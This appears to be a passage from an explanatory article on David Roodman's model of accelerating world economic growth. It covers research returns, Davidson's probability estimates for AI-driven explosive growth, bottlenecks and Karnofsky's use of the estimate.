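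The same concession weakens one of Roodman's own arguments. In the exchange with Garfinkel, he noted that giving his model even a tiny weight makes the expected value of future output infinite. But if the infinity only marks the point where the model breaks down, the infinite expected value is meaningless too. That leaves the more modest claim that very large changes deserve more weight than they get in conventional forecasts.

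The equation doesn't specify the growth rate at which it stops applying. That rate could be 1% an hour or 30% a year. The record since 1960 is also consistent with the equation having stopped applying at about 5% a year, before Roodman fitted it.

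## What does the estimate add to arguments about AI-driven growth?

AI doesn't appear in Roodman's equation or data. Roodman calls it "the most plausible channel" for another economic explosion because of growth theory, not because of the fit. In that theory, growth accelerates when extra output increases everything that goes into producing more, including people and ideas. Falling birth rates broke that cycle more than a century ago, and AI that can do people's work might restore it. Roodman's estimate supports this argument by suggesting that the cycle operated for thousands of years, and the argument hardly depends on the date of 2047.

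### Why steady growth is an assumption

Economists usually model production as combining labour, capital (machines and buildings), human capital (skills) and technology (know-how). An input is endogenous if its growth depends on output, as when a company spends part of its earnings on a new factory. An exogenous input grows at a rate set outside the model.

Robert Solow's growth model from the 1950s, still a standard one, explains how capital accumulates but takes labour and technology as given. Adding machines without adding workers brings smaller and smaller gains, so investment can't sustain growth by itself. In the long run, income per person grows only as fast as technology does. Modellers usually assume that technology improves at a constant rate, such as 1% a year, so the model predicts steady growth. Roodman objects that this assumes the conclusion. The assumption also implies that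 a society's wealth has no effect on how fast it innovates, although richer societies spend more on research.

When Roodman makes every input endogenous, steady growth almost never occurs. Depending on where the economy starts, its inputs either shrink towards zero or grow explosively together.

Technology drives the acceleration because any number of people can use the same idea at once. A second factory needs its own machines and workers, but it can use the first one's designs. Doubling all the ordinary inputs therefore doubles output, while doubling both those inputs and technology quadruples it.

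Roodman illustrates this with an economy that starts with one unit of each input and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, people reinvest enough to add one unit to each input, which doubles it, and output rises to 2 × 2 = 4. With four times as much output to reinvest, the next generation adds four units to each input, taking it from 2 to 6. Each input has tripled, so output grows by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9, to 36. The last row below shows one more generation.

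| Generation | Units of each input | Output | Increase in output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 1 | 1 | |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 4-fold |
| 2 | 6 | 36 | 9-fold |
| 3 | 42 | 1,764 | 49-fold |

If technology had stayed at one unit, output would have gone from 1 to 2 to 4 to 8, which is ordinary exponential growth.

A more detailed simulation by Roodman shows how such an economy can stagnate for centuries before it takes off. Each year it puts 25% of output into capital, 20% into supporting the population, 4% into education and 2.5% into research, while a small share of every input wears out or dies. Population starts at 1. If the other inputs start at 0.03117, the economy hardly grows for centuries and then explodes around 1800, but if they start about 0.3% lower, at 0.03107, it never escapes poverty. Roodman picked the higher number to get a takeoff at about the right time, so the simulation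 shows only that the theory can produce a history like ours. The same simulated economy collapsed once Roodman let production use up its natural resources, so takeoff doesn't guarantee lasting growth either.

Steady growth could still have a cause that this model omits. In a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson reviewed economists' attempts to explain steady growth. Most of their models produce it only if some parameter takes an exact value, and growth explodes or dies out if the value is slightly off. In a 2020 model by Pietro Peretto, faster innovation attracts new firms, which spread research spending more thinly and so hold growth steady. But the model also implies that the number of firms should grow faster than the population, while in many industries a few firms have become more dominant.

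Davidson prefers the explanation that a growing population supplies more researchers, which works even if ideas get harder to find. Because population growth is slowing, this theory predicts slower economic growth this century unless something makes up for the shortfall in researchers.

### Are ideas getting harder to find?

In 2020 the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues presented evidence that ideas are getting harder to find. In the United States, research effort has had to grow rapidly to keep technology improving at the same pace. Whether this rules out an explosion in growth driven by innovation depends on how steeply the returns to research fall.

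Roodman uses a number, *φ* (phi), to describe how the yield of research spending depends on the level of technology. If *φ* is zero, a given amount of spending adds the same amount of technology however advanced the society is. If *φ* is negative, each advance makes the next one more expensive. With *φ* at −3, for example, doubling the level of technology cuts the yield of research spending to an eighth.

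Roodman didn't estimate *φ* from data on research. He inferred it from the scale effect, using an approximation that assumes, among other things, that doubling labour, capital and skills together doubles output:

*φ* ≈ 2*B* − 1/(2*B*) = 2 × 0.552 − 1/(2 × 0.552) ≈ 0.20

The standard error is 0.18, so the estimate is consistent with constant returns over the long run. The other versions of the GWP series give values from −0.31 to 0.47. When Roodman adapted Bloom's calculations for 1930 to 2015 to the same model, he got about −3. Ideas may therefore have become harder to find in the last century but not over the previous ten thousand years.

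Even a value of −3 doesn't prevent an explosion if output feeds enough of the other inputs. Let *r* be the percentage by which output rises when all the endogenous inputs except technology rise by 1%. Rearranging Roodman's condition for instability shows that the economy can explode if

*φ* > −*r* / (1 − *r*)

In Roodman's simulated economy, capital, population and skills all grow with output, so *r* is 0.9 and the threshold is −9. If only capital grows with output, *r* is about 0.4 and the threshold is −0.67. With *φ* at −3, the economy can explode if its population grows with output, but not if capital alone does.

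### From more people to more AI

Davidson uses this difference to explain why growth stopped accelerating. For most of history, growth sped up through the cycle Kremer described, in which more people produced more ideas, more ideas raised output, and more output supported a larger population. From about 1880, people in developed countries had fewer children as they got richer. Extra output no longer led to a larger population, and growth in the richest countries settled at a roughly constant rate.

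Davidson thinks falling returns to research probably weren't the main cause, and the thresholds above show why. For any *φ* between −9 and −0.67, growth accelerates if population responds to output and stays steady if it doesn't.

AI could restore the missing link. If companies could build robots that did any job for less than a human worker costs, extra output would pay for more robots, some of which would do research and come up with ideas that raised output further. In the formula, AI raises *r* by letting capital do work that previously required people. With *φ* at −3, the tipping point is an *r* of 0.75, so growth could begin to accelerate before machines could do every job. Davidson puts limited weight on this exact threshold because more general models don't reproduce it.

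The case for AI-driven growth is stronger if the population cycle sped up growth in the past. Roodman's estimate is some evidence that it did, since he finds a scale effect above zero, as the theory predicts. Kremer found separate evidence in five regions that had long been isolated from one another. Their ranking by technology in 1500 exactly matched their ranking by population in 10,000 BCE. The probability of a perfect match by chance is 1 in 120, though Davidson leaves open whether something other than population explains the match better.

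Roodman's estimate of research returns fits this explanation less well. His *φ* of 0.20 is above −0.67, so growth should have kept accelerating after 1880 even without the population link. Davidson takes the fact that it didn't as strong evidence that 0.20 is too high for the modern economy. The estimate may include one-off gains, such as better institutions for research. Using only data since 1000 CE lowers it to −1.3, which is compatible with steady growth. Because the estimate changes so much with the starting date, it is a poor guide to how research would respond to AI.

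Some models predict explosive growth from AI without using ancient history. In a 2001 model, Hanson let computers replace workers and assumed that computer capital became twice as productive every two years. Full automation raised growth from 4.3% to 45% a year.

### Davidson's dates and probabilities

Roodman's model gives a median of 2043 for the first year of explosive growth, with an 80% range from 2034 to 2065. Davidson puts more weight on a modified version that starts from actual recent growth. This version divides the past into periods in which output rose by 60%, calculates the change in growth rate between successive periods, and draws future changes at random from those past changes, favouring recent ones. Its median is 2093, with a 10% chance of explosive growth by 2036 and a 15% chance that it never happens.

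Neither median feeds directly into Davidson's overall probability. The Open Philanthropy report builds that up from separate judgments:

1. There is a 45% chance that by 2080 AI will be able to do anything a top human worker could do remotely.
2. There is an 80% chance that such AI would tend to cause explosive growth.
3. There is a 75% chance that no unexpected bottleneck would prevent it.

Multiplying these gives 27%. Davidson adds a small allowance for other causes and rounds the total to about a 30% probability of explosive growth in income per head, beginning by 2100 and lasting more than ten years. The main text gives a more cautious "> 10%", and Davidson writes that on a different day the figure might be as low as 15% or as high as 60%.

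Roodman's work is mainly relevant to the 80% figure, which partly reflects how well ideas-based theories explain long-run growth. The most outdated figure is the 45% chance, estimated in 2021, that such AI will arrive by 2080. If that chance were 100%, the same calculation would give 60%.

### Bottlenecks

These models already allow for diminishing returns to research, but bottlenecks are harder to put into a formula. Suppose AI does nine-tenths of a job instantly, while a person takes as long as before to do the remaining tenth. The job gets ten times faster, and better AI can't speed it up further. In 2017 the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues modelled an economy with the same problem. In their model, automation raises growth only temporarily if people still have to do some essential tasks. Davidson replies that companies might eventually automate every essential task, or reorganise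 work to avoid the ones they can't, and that even a temporary boost could be large.

Regulation, scarce materials and slow physical experiments could also hold growth back. Davidson answers that the rewards for removing such obstacles would be huge and that only one country would need to remove them. Large economies have already grown 10% a year while catching up, and people manage businesses that grow 30% a year. These comparisons are weaker than they look, because a business can grow that fast by hiring workers and buying materials from the rest of the economy, which the world as a whole can't do. Davidson acknowledges doing very little research on bottlenecks, so the 75% is one of the least secure numbers in the calculation.

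Another objection is that an approaching growth explosion should already be visible in some part of the economy. The economist William Nordhaus ran seven tests for this on American data. Five showed no sign of an explosion, and the other two showed the economy moving toward one so slowly that it would not arrive until around 2100. Davidson took the results as evidence against explosive growth by 2040, but not against it later in the century.

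### Karnofsky's use of the estimate

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, used Roodman's work in his "most important century" series on the blog Cold Takes. Karnofsky argues there that advanced AI could speed up science and technology so much that this century becomes the most important in human history. One post cites Roodman's extrapolation as implying infinite growth this century. Karnofsky also points out that growth has been far from constant over thousands of years, in reply to people who think an AI-driven explosion would break a pattern of constant growth.

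Garfinkel suspects that growth didn't accelerate gradually. In *A note on historical economic growth* on Cold Takes, Karnofsky writes that if better data showed this, the theoretical case for AI-driven growth would be unaffected. He says the overall argument would be "some amount weaker", but the conclusions would still look about right.

Karnofsky would then replace Roodman's extrapolation with Hanson's growth modes, which suggest a jump within about a century to an economy that doubles every two weeks. Even if the next mode doubled output only every two years, twenty doublings would make the economy a million times larger in 40 years. He grants that there is no strong reason to expect a regular pattern in growth modes.

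If Karnofsky's conclusions would hold without Roodman's estimate, they can't depend on it very heavily. The views of Roodman, Davidson and Karnofsky also aren't three independent endorsements, because Roodman and Davidson were colleagues who commented on each other's drafts, and Karnofsky prompted Davidson's investigation.

### Recent work on AI and growth

More recent arguments focus on AI itself. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu start from the possibility that an AI workforce could expand very quickly. They weigh this against objections including regulation, production bottlenecks and the pace of automation, and conclude that explosive growth is plausible but that nobody should be highly confident of it. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) treats a runaway cycle as plausible once AI automates research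 and development. In 2026 Davidson, Basil Halperin, Tom Houlden and Anton Korinek studied the narrower case in which AI automates AI research. Such a cycle could start whether or not growth accelerated in ancient times.

World output is still growing about 3% a year, with no sign of such a cycle yet. That doesn't rule one out, because AI progress raises output only when businesses use AI for enough of their work.

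A few years of ordinary growth neither confirm nor refute Roodman's model, which has no variable for AI and includes random shocks that allow for such years. To test whether AI and economic growth reinforce each other, researchers would have to find out whether AI raises output across the economy and whether that extra output pays for more AI workers.
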